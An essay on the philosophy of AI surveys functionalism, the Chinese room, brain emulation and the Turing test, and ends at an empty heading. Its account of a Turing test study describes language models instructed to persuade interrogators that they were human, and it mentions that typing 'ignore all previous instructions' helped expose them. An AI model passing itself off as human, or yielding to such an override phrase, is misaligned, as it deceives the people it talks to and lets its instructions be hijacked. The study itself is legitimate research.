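# Philosophy of mind and the claim that artificial intelligence will match or exceed human intelligence

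## What is claimed about machine intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines, in practice computers, that do what people need intelligence to do. The philosophy of AI asks how much such machines could achieve and whether any of them could think, understand or feel. Parts of the subject are older than the computer. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes treated speech as the mark of thought and concluded that animals do not think. The modern debate begins with the mathematician Alan Turing, whose *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opened with the question "Can machines think?" and then replaced it with a test of conversation called the imitation game. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that a computer could give all the right answers without understanding anything.

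Turing and Searle were not quite arguing about the same thing, and much of the later literature has the same trouble. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artificial Intelligence* separates two questions, whether machines can think at all and whether machine intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. For present purposes a finer division works better. People who say that AI will match or exceed human intelligence may be making any of four claims:

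1. Possibility: some machine could do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Date: such a machine will exist by a certain year.
3. Overtaking: machines will go on from there to exceed the best humans.
4. Mind: such machines would think, understand or have experiences.

Anyone who predicts when AI will reach human level accepts that it can, but a person can accept the possibility without predicting a date. A person can also expect AI to overtake humans soon after reaching their level without having a firm view about when it will reach it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom held roughly this position in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, compared his view with a 2013 survey of the most cited authors in the field. Their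 median answers gave machines a 10% chance of doing most human professions as well as a typical person by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom thought these figures gave too little probability to late arrival, but he also thought that superintelligence would probably follow soon after the first human-level system. Searle, reviewing the book, took him to be warning that intelligent computers were coming soon, which confuses when human-level AI will arrive with how quickly superintelligence will follow. MIRI compared this to believing that quantum computers will overturn computer security as soon as they arrive, which doesn't require believing that they will arrive soon.

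### A chess program

Chess shows how the claim about minds can be separated from the other three. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Garry Kasparov recalled playing 32 games against the best machines of the leading chess-computer makers and winning them all. Eleven years later he narrowly beat Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, and in 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat him over six games. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that only a year before he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. He also noticed that many people were now hurrying to explain that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent.

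A performance claim is about what machines can or will be able to do, whatever goes on inside them. "Deep Blue can beat the world champion" is one example. A mind claim says that a machine has, or could have, thought, understanding or experience, as in "Deep Blue thinks about its moves." Deep Blue's match against the world champion settled the first claim but not the second, because people who disagree about whether Deep Blue has a mind agree that it won.

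The philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle both accepted that a computer can win at chess, so further games would not have settled their disagreement about whether it does what a human player does. In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), Dennett asked those who say that a computer does not "really" play chess what really playing chess would be. He argued that Kasparov's brain, as far as anyone knows, is also a search engine, with excellent methods for ignoring unpromising lines, and that "insight" is only a name for a process Kasparov cannot observe in himself. Searle took the other side in a 1999 exchange of letters with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that a pocket calculator is better than he is at producing answers to arithmetic problems, yet nobody infers that it goes through the conscious thinking that he does.

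Dennett found one weakness in the chess machines of his day. They could not judge when to accept a draw, because that decision depends on boredom, embarrassment and having other things to do, which are not on the board. A claim about a machine's performance therefore needs to state the task. Evidence that a machine plays better moves than any human is not evidence that it handles everything a human player handles at a tournament.

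### Algorithms and universal machines

Deep Blue chose its moves by following an algorithm, a fixed list of steps that anyone or anything can carry out without judgement. This kind of chess algorithm lists the legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then the answers to those replies. It gives the resulting positions a score and picks the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. There are far too many possible games to search them all, so the program also needs rules for abandoning some lines of play early.

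Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk, who in 1950 could still be called a "computer". The clerk calculated by following a book of rules, with plenty of paper and no authority to depart from the rules. In the machine, the store replaces the paper and the rule book, the executive unit performs the single operations, and the control makes sure that the instructions are followed in the right order. In Turing's example, the instruction 6809430217 makes the machine add the numbers in positions 6809 and 4302 of the store and put the sum back into 4302. The last two digits, 17, mean "add". Other instructions are conditional, such as jumping to another part of the list if a certain position contains zero and otherwise carrying on. Conditional jumps let a short program repeat the same steps until some condition is met, and nearly all the power of programming depends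 on them.

In 1936 Turing had described an even simpler device, now called a Turing machine. It has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, and it reads one square at a time. The symbol on that square and the machine's current condition determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Alonzo Church had independently identified the same set of calculations using a different method. The Church–Turing thesis is the widely accepted view that this set contains everything anyone can work out by rote.

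The rules of any such machine form a finite table, so another machine's tape can hold them. Turing showed that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can read any such table and do whatever the machine it describes would do. His 1950 paper gives the example of a wheel that clicks through three positions and lights a lamp in one of them. A small table gives the next position for each current position and lever setting, and a computer that holds this table can reproduce the lamp's behaviour exactly. A computer can do the same for any machine that moves in distinct steps, if it has enough memory and time. These requirements are large in practice. The Manchester computer that Turing worked with could store about 165,000 binary digits, or some 20 kilobytes.

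Universality makes philosophical arguments about computers very general. Any digital computer can do a task that another can do, given enough memory and time, and a faster chip would not help with a task that no program could do. The material a computer is made of does not matter either. Turing observed that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century and never finished, was to work by wheels and cards, so the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers is only a superficial similarity.

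Universality does not settle whether the brain works by computation. Computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, is a further claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is also logically independent of the claim that some computers think. Some artificial computation might be thought even if some human thought is not computation, or all thought might be computation of a kind that no artificial computer performs.

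### Neural networks and language models

Programmers wrote the rules for Deep Blue, whereas most current AI systems are made by training neural networks. A neural network is a large collection of simple units with numerical connections between them, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of its connections, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. At first the strengths are random and the output is useless. Training consists of repeatedly giving the network an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and changing every strength slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and often nobody can state them. Turing foresaw something like this, since he wanted the word "machine" to include working devices whose builders cannot satisfactorily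 describe how they work.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Given "the bishop moves along the", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, including a high probability to "diagonal". To write a paragraph, the system picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

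Neural networks may escape some of the old arguments about programs, in particular those about the limits of hand-written rules, because no one programmed their knowledge into them. But a trained network running on an ordinary computer is still a long series of multiplications and additions, which a clerk with enough paper could in principle work through. A sound argument about everything a digital computer could do therefore applies to a language model as much as to a chess program.

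### Weak and strong AI

Searle meant his argument to be of this general sort. His example was a Yale program that answered questions about simple stories, but he said the same reasoning would apply to any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena. He was attacking strong AI, which he distinguished from weak AI. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because it lets psychologists state and test their hypotheses more rigorously. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", and that its program therefore explains human thinking.

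Searle denied that running a program is ever enough to produce a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, at least for the purposes of that paper, and he did not say that computers would perform badly. His thought experiment, the Chinese room, assumes that a program's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He considered brains to be machines and did not think that only living tissue could have a mind. He told Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books that he saw no objection in principle to artificial hardware that duplicated the brain's power to cause consciousness.

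The meanings of these terms have since changed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a usage in which weak AI is the view that machines do or will act intelligently, and strong AI is the view that such action can be real intelligence. This is close to the distinction between performance claims and mind claims. Other writers use "strong AI" for AI that matches human ability, so a reader may mistake an argument against machine understanding for one against machine ability.

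MIRI reports that Searle, in his review of Bostrom, argued that superintelligent computers rising up against us are not a real danger, because computers have no beliefs, desires or motivations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a reply to other critics that MIRI sets beside the review, saw the problem as the ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Bostrom defined superintelligence in a way that left consciousness open. Searle's premise is a claim about minds, and even if it is true, it does not support his conclusion. He himself found it easy to imagine robots that a person had programmed to kill everyone in sight, so by his own account a machine without motives can do a great deal of harm. To conclude that unconscious machines will not act dangerously on their own, he would need a separate argument about what they can do.

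### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost all of them. Both terms refer only to performance, not to whether the system has experiences.

People define AGI in different ways. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) collected about twenty definitions of AGI and related ideas, and warned that the shared word gives a false impression of agreement. In an early definition from 1997, Mark Gubrud described systems that could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle, and added that they need not be conscious. In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023,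 Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar defined it as AI that can perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which many others would call superintelligence.

People who disagree about machine intelligence may be using different thresholds. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers took up the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. A machine that did every mental task as well as an average office worker would count as AI for Chalmers but fall well short of AGI for Suleyman and Bhaskar. Two people could therefore agree on everything a machine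 did and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Defining "intelligence" itself is harder than choosing a threshold.

### One question for every position

An argument about minds may not limit how well machines can perform, so the question for each philosophical position is whether it implies that a machine must fail at some task.

A task here is something an observer can judge by its result. Writing a poem that moves its readers is a task, but requiring the writer to mean it adds a claim about the mind. A long record of failure does not show that machines "must" fail. Bostrom noted that people who said machines would never do certain things have repeatedly been wrong, although he thought practitioners more often erred by underestimating how hard their problems were. "Machine" means a digital computer running a program, with or without a robot body, unless a position concerns something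 narrower.

Neither answer alone settles whether AI will match or exceed human intelligence. Success may take centuries even if nothing rules it out, or people may never pursue it. Machines that must fail at one task could still do almost everything else, in which case AGI as defined above would remain possible. This depends largely on which task they must fail at.

| Position | Central idea | Must a machine fail at some task? |
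|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | What makes something a mental state is its causal role, whatever the material | No such task follows |
| Behavioural tests | Sufficiently intelligent behaviour is good reason to call a machine intelligent | No such task follows |
| The Chinese room | Running a program is never enough for understanding | No; Searle grants the performance and denies the understanding |
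| Doubts about language models | Text alone does not connect words to the things they stand for | Depends on the version: some predict failures, others deny only understanding |
| Embodiment and skill | Intelligence rests on bodily skill and common sense that explicit rules cannot capture | Yes for machines that lack what the argument requires; open for others |
| Gödelian arguments | Human mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed program can prove | Yes, in mathematics |
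| Complexity arguments | Human thought is too complex to model, or a system that matches it is too hard to find | Yes, somewhere in the full range of human tasks |

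## Functionalism and the possibility of thinking machines

Most arguments that a machine could think begin from functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), this is the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, regardless of its internal make-up. The idea has roots in Aristotle's account of the soul and Thomas Hobbes's view of the mind as a calculating machine, but philosophers did not fully develop it until the last third of the twentieth century. In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam formulated the version most closely tied to computers.

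### Putnam's machine tables

Putnam took his model from the table of rules that defines a Turing machine. A vending machine that sells tea for £2 and takes £1 and £2 coins has a table small enough to print.

| Current state | £1 goes in | £2 goes in |
|---|---|---|
| A | Give nothing; go to B | Give tea; stay in A |
| B | Give tea; go to A | Give tea and £1 change; go to A |

The machine is in state B when it has taken £1 and given nothing for it yet. An engineer could build B out of a lever, a relay or a few transistors, and it would still be B as long as each coin had the effect shown in the table. Any explanation of what the machine does has to mention B, since a £1 coin produces tea in state B and nothing in state A. Functionalists think behaviourists left out inner states of this kind when they hoped to define mental states by the behaviour that follows a given stimulus.

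Putnam's suggestion was that pain is also a state in a table. A very crude version would look like this:

| Current state | Injury | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| No pain | Cry out; go to pain | Do nothing; stay in no pain |
| Pain | Cry out again; stay in pain | Relax; go to no pain |

A buzzer with two settings could satisfy this table, and nobody thinks that a buzzer feels pain. A realistic table for pain would need an enormous number of states, because what people in pain do also depends on what they believe, want and remember. For example, someone in pain may keep quiet if they think that crying out will wake a baby.

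In this version, as Ned Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a mental state is a total state of the machine, and the table describes inputs and outputs in non-mental terms, which keeps the definition from being circular. One awkward result is that, because a machine is in only one total state at a time, a person who is in pain and thinks it is raining is in a different state from a person who is in pain and doesn't think so. Later versions of functionalism keep the central idea but treat pains and beliefs as separate states that act on one another.

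### Multiple realizability and computation

If B can be a lever or a relay, perhaps pain can occur in very different bodies. This idea is called multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes it as a premise in the most influential argument against identifying mental states with brain states. If pain were identical to a kind of human brain state, an octopus, whose nervous system is very unlike ours, could not have it.

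Putnam's claim was empirical. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) quotes his 1967 judgement that such cases were "overwhelmingly probable", and thinks they are less likely than he supposed. She also reports a reply by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale. Human and octopus brains have much in common if we describe them as loosely as we usually describe pain. If we describe both brains and pains in more detail, the brains differ, but so do the pains. Either way, it is harder than it looks to find the same mental state in two really different kinds of brain.

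Computationalism adds that these roles are steps in a computation. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish the view that a mind depends only on which outputs go with which inputs from the view that the method matters too. For example, bubble sort puts a list in order by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, while merge sort orders small pieces and combines them, but both turn the same input into the same output. A claim that AI will match or exceed human performance requires only the right outputs, whatever method produces them.

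The Church–Turing thesis is about outputs in this sense, and only those that a person could work out by rote. The claim that computers can simulate every physical process, known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, is stronger and needs support from physics.

In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed the bolder hypothesis that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined such a system as a machine that builds, changes and erases expressions made of symbols, which are patterns that stand for things. They treated the hypothesis as empirical and supported it with programs that solved problems and with studies of people thinking aloud.

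Neural networks cast doubt on the hypothesis's claim that a symbol system is necessary for intelligence, because it is unclear whether a trained network contains symbols of the kind Newell and Simon had in mind. They do not challenge the claim that a symbol system is sufficient, since the computer that runs the network manipulates symbols even if the network itself does not. But the sufficiency claim is also hard to refute. Newell and Simon meant that some symbol system, suitably organised and large enough, would be intelligent, so the failure of any particular program is weak evidence against it.

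### The emulation argument

None of this yet shows that a computer could do what people do. In 2010 Chalmers offered an argument that starts from the one thing known to have human intelligence, the human brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate that machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents people from using the capacity.

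As before, "AI" means artificial intelligence of at least average human level, and "before long" means within centuries. The last clause covers disasters, loss of interest and deliberate prevention.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in a lawful way. Every organ other than the brain seems to be one. A critic who denies that the brain is one too would most naturally argue, as Descartes did, that something non-physical acts on it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence of such an influence. He adds that it might be possible to emulate even a non-physical influence on behaviour, though he does not treat the matter as entirely settled.

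He gives two arguments for the second premise. The first is that computers can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can simulate anything built out of them. The second is that scientists are steadily getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no limit in sight. The first argument supports the claim that emulation is possible, but a simulation that is possible in principle may need more computing power than anyone will ever have. Only the second supports "before long", and it does so loosely.

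The third premise is nearly true by definition. Chalmers defines an emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour, and he stipulates that intelligence, for this argument, is a matter of behaviour alone. Searle and Block think an emulation might have no mind, but they could still accept the conclusion because the argument is only about behaviour.

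Other critics, among them the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose, have argued that the brain does not work like a conventional computer program. Chalmers replies that AI need not be a computer program. Penrose, for example, thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he accepts that the brain is mechanical, so people might build a device that uses the same processes. This reply supports only a weaker conclusion, because an artificial system that has to copy the brain's special physics is not a digital computer. The arguments of Lucas and Penrose would have to be refuted directly before the conclusion covered the machines that people now build.

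Chalmers's second argument appeals to evolution rather than to copying the brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A critic can answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

### Replacing neurons one by one

Suppose a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron in a living brain, records how the neuron responds to signals, and takes its place. The device then does the same with a neighbouring neuron, and so on until none are left. Zenon Pylyshyn described a case like this in 1980, and Chalmers developed it. If each replacement responds exactly as the original did, the person goes on talking and solving problems as before, and by the end a wholly artificial system is doing everything the brain did.

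Chalmers uses the case of a brain whose neurons are gradually replaced by silicon chips with the same function mainly to argue about consciousness. During the replacement, experience would have to vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded gradually, there would be people who had lost most of their experience but sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. He concludes that experience most probably stays, and that consciousness depends on causal organisation rather than material.

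The case proves less about performance than it seems to, because it assumes that the new parts do exactly what the old ones did. Unchanged behaviour follows automatically from that assumption, but whether anyone could make such parts is in doubt.

### Could a rock run the program?

Functionalism depends on there being a fact about which causal organisation a brain or a computer has. Putnam himself came to think that there is no such fact, and gave a proof in the appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) reconstructs the proof. A finite-state automaton is a machine defined by a table like the ones above, and Putnam's example alternates between states A and B. A rock's exact physical condition is always changing, so the rock goes through a different set of conditions in each of the seven minutes between 12:00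 and 12:07. If we group the first, third, fifth and seventh sets as state A and the others as state B, the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the table requires.

The same argument works for any table without inputs. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, and Shagrir discusses his claim alongside Putnam's in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. If these claims are right, and having a mind only requires running the right program, then rocks and walls have minds.

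Chalmers replied that running a program involves more than passing through the right sequence of states once. If the system were in state A, it would have to go to B, however it got to A. A gust of wind at 12:03 would have put the rock in a physical state outside the pattern. A program's table will also usually contain rows that a particular run never reaches, and nothing in Putnam's grouping of the rock's states corresponds to them.

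He then found a way around his own reply. If the rock has a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, meaning a part that stays at whatever setting it has, then their combined states can be grouped to satisfy every row of any table without inputs, including the unused rows. He eventually answered this by changing the kind of automaton. In a realistic model of a mind, the total state has many parts, each of which affects the others. To implement this model, a physical system must have separate parts that affect each other in the same pattern, and very few objects have such parts.

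Some philosophers remain unpersuaded. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argued for the weaker claim that every open system reproduces a single run of an automaton over a limited time. If experience depends on what a system actually does, it is odd for experience to depend also on what the system would have done in other circumstances. Shagrir worries instead that one system may satisfy Chalmers's conditions for several automata at once, which seems to give it several minds.

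The dispute matters to claims that machines have minds, but hardly at all to claims about how well they perform. Nobody can use a rock to write a letter, even if some grouping of its states matches WordStar. Reading the letter off the rock would require a key to its states, and making the key would require working out what WordStar does. A useful machine has to take inputs from the world and deliver outputs that people can use without redoing the computation themselves.

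### How much detail matters

Cao objects that the brain's function may depend on its material far more than the vending machine's does. Neurons do more than send all-or-nothing electrical pulses. Some of their signals travel by nitric oxide, which diffuses through tissue instead of crossing a single junction. Cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons, and experimenters have found that astrocytes directly control startle responses in fruit flies. Neurons also change with use, so the same input later has a different effect. A replacement part would have to do all of this at the right speed, and Cao doubts that anything very unlike a neuron could.

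Simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. If a brain emulation had to include that level of detail, it might be physically impossible in the time and space available, even though a universal computer could run it in principle. This is the most serious challenge to Chalmers's second premise.

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. A replacement neuron might respond a millisecond late, and such small differences build up as more neurons are replaced. Chalmers had argued that neurons are noisy, so a substitute only has to stay within the range of responses the original might have given. Godfrey-Smith replies that this standard applies to only one response at a time, whereas living neurons keep changing as a result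 of their own activity, so the effects of small differences would compound over months.

Godfrey-Smith may well be right that the duplicate would drift, but the emulation argument requires only that it approximate human patterns of behaviour. If the artificial brain gradually became that of a somewhat different person of ordinary intelligence, it would still be AI in Chalmers's sense. To block the argument, a critic would have to show that the drift leads to breakdown, which Godfrey-Smith does not claim. His main concern is felt experience. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), he suggests that the make-up of nervous systems may matter a great deal to feeling and less to intelligence.

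Cao limits her conclusion in a similar way. Her doubts concern the whole collection of states that make up a mind in everyday life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, since fewer properties of the brain matter to them and artificial networks have had striking successes there. AGI falls between these cases because it covers nearly all cognitive tasks, but a system could perhaps do each of them without being organised like a person.

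### Where whole-brain emulation stands

Which details matter is an empirical question that people trying to build emulations will have to answer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field as of that autumn, distinguishes simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Chalmers uses "emulation" more loosely, requiring only that it result in approximately the same behaviour.

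An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring and recordings of its activity, and mapping is further along. Researchers have complete maps for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The largest dense map from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes.

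Recording neural activity is harder because the animal has to be alive. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, one by one. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the neurons in the worm, but they usually last minutes or hours and are too slow to catch every pulse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording whole mammalian brains this way will remain impossible for the foreseeable future, so anyone who wants to emulate one will have to infer much of what its neurons do from the map.

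Models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond in feeding and grooming. Supercomputers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but these were tests of hardware, with greatly simplified neurons and no map of any actual person's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues found no model that scores well on all ten features they rated. They also leave open whether an emulation must include astrocytes and similar cells, particular proteins, or the chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave, the question Cao raises.

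Forecasts about brain emulation have a poor record. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project followed in 2013 with roughly €1 billion. Several of the original goals proved harder than expected, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report's website (2025). The same website describes faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, as increasingly plausible and possible within the decade. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "likely a few decades". A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, so emulating a fly would test the method but would not show that it works at human scale.

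### Consequences for forecasts

Functionalism gives no reason in principle to think that AI must fall short of human ability. Anyone who holds that silicon is the wrong material for intelligence therefore has to name a task that depends on the material and explain why it does. But functionalism does not imply a date for human-level AI. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He based this on the history of AI, particularly his view that the missing ingredient was software. Another functionalist could accept the same argument, read the same history, and put the date at 2030 or 2300.

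The emulation argument also does not show whether present methods will work. A language model is not a copy of a brain, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from emulations. If functionalism is true, some organisation of parts produces human-level performance, but training a network to predict text may or may not produce such an organisation. Slow progress on emulation is weak evidence against AI by other routes, since engineers do not have to reproduce how a brain does a task to build a system that does it. A perfect emulation would only match the person it copied, and Chalmers relies on a separate argument to get from human-level machines to machines that exceed us.

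## Intelligent behaviour as the test of intelligence

Functionalists define a mental state partly by its effects on other states inside the system, but some philosophers and computer scientists think people can judge whether a system is intelligent without looking inside it. A cautious form of this view treats a system's behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A bolder form, behaviourism about intelligence, holds that intelligence consists entirely in intelligent behaviour, so that knowing everything a machine does and would do is enough to settle whether it is intelligent. A single system that behaved intelligently without being intelligent would refute the bolder form but only weaken the cautious one.

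### The imitation game

Turing began with a game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but saying that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Most later versions use a simpler game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

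Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" because answering it would have required defining "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage fixed their meanings, the answer would have to come from something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He claimed only that his new question was closely related to the old one and used less ambiguous words, so readers can take the game as a definition of thinking or merely as good evidence of it. The players type their answers so that the interrogator can't judge them by voice or looks, but the interrogator can still raise almost any subject.

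He also predicted that by the end of the century, a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. These figures come from KubeDojo's *Chapter 10*, a short history of the game. A billion binary digits is roughly 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times what the Manchester computer could hold.

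The 70% was a prediction that the machine would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time, though people sometimes take it for a pass mark. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would fool the interrogator half the time. Ordinary computers had far more than 125 megabytes of storage by 2000, so Turing was not too optimistic about hardware. But Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, report that no system had passed the standard test in 75 years of attempts before their experiment.

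### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett developed a general reason for taking behaviour this seriously in essays from 1971 onwards and in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical condition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, decide what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do what those beliefs and wants give it reason to do.

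Anyone who plays chess against a computer takes the intentional stance. No player can follow the voltages in the chips, and few know the program. But a player who leaves a queen undefended can predict that the computer will take it, because the computer "wants" to win and "sees" that the queen is undefended.

Dennett held that if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it has them. A stone does not qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing about it that we did not already know. Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. He thought they would still miss something real, the pattern that lets an ordinary person predict, from one telephone call, that someone will arrive for dinner with a bottle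 of wine.

To some critics this looked like the old behaviourism. Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne called their paper "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism", and Dennett answered it in *Get Real*. But his view avoids one standard objection to behaviourism, that no one can define a desire by the behaviour it produces without mentioning beliefs. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will reach for the cone in front of them only if they believe it is ice cream. Dennett attributes beliefs and desires together, rather than defining each desire separately, and judges the whole set by how well it predicts behaviour.

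If Dennett is right, claims about performance and claims about mind are less distinct than they seem, at least for belief and desire. On his view, whether a language model believes something depends on whether treating it as a believer predicts what it will do across many situations. A model that affirms a statement under one wording and denies it under another is hard to predict, so observers can find that it lacks a stable belief without examining its internal workings. Searle would reply that the model only behaves as if it believed things. For Dennett, a system that behaves this way thoroughly enough and in every circumstance does have beliefs.

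### The game with language models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific. Each participant took part in eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, then said which was the person, how confident they were and why they had chosen that answer. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 rounds, which typically ran to eight messages.

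The experimenters tested two recent language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. In the plain version, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. In the persona version, they also told it to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, rarely writes more than five words, leaves out full stops and doesn't know very much. For comparison, they tested an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

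| System | Judged human, all games | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa, plain instructions | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, plain instructions | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, plain instructions | 21% | 17% | 25% |

An interrogator guessing at random would judge the machine to be the human half the time. In both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, and so more often than they chose the actual human. They chose ELIZA far less than half the time, so they were not simply guessing.

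The persona made a large difference, and Jones and Bergen chose it after testing five prompts and seven models. They argue that this does not shift the credit to whoever wrote the prompt, since developers could train a model to behave that way permanently. This seems right as far as performance goes, because a system that can play a convincing teenager when told to still has that ability.

Turing's 30% threshold is easy to reach. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached it overall even without a persona, and ELIZA nearly did among the Prolific workers. The result depends as much on the interrogator's idea of a machine as on the machine itself. Many people who judged ELIZA to be human said it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, a reason no one would have given in 1966, when ELIZA was published.

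How interrogators used their five minutes also limits what the experiment measured. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged someone human for not knowing something. Saying something strange or typing "ignore all previous instructions" also worked well, but few people tried either. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is fundamentally a test of being humanlike. GPT-4.5 passed partly because its answers didn't show the full range of its knowledge, so although the result is good evidence that it can pass for a human stranger in a short typed conversation, it reveals little about the range of tasks it can do. For the same reason, GPT-4o's failure doesn't show that it was less capable than a chatbot from the 1960s.

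### Block's look-up machine

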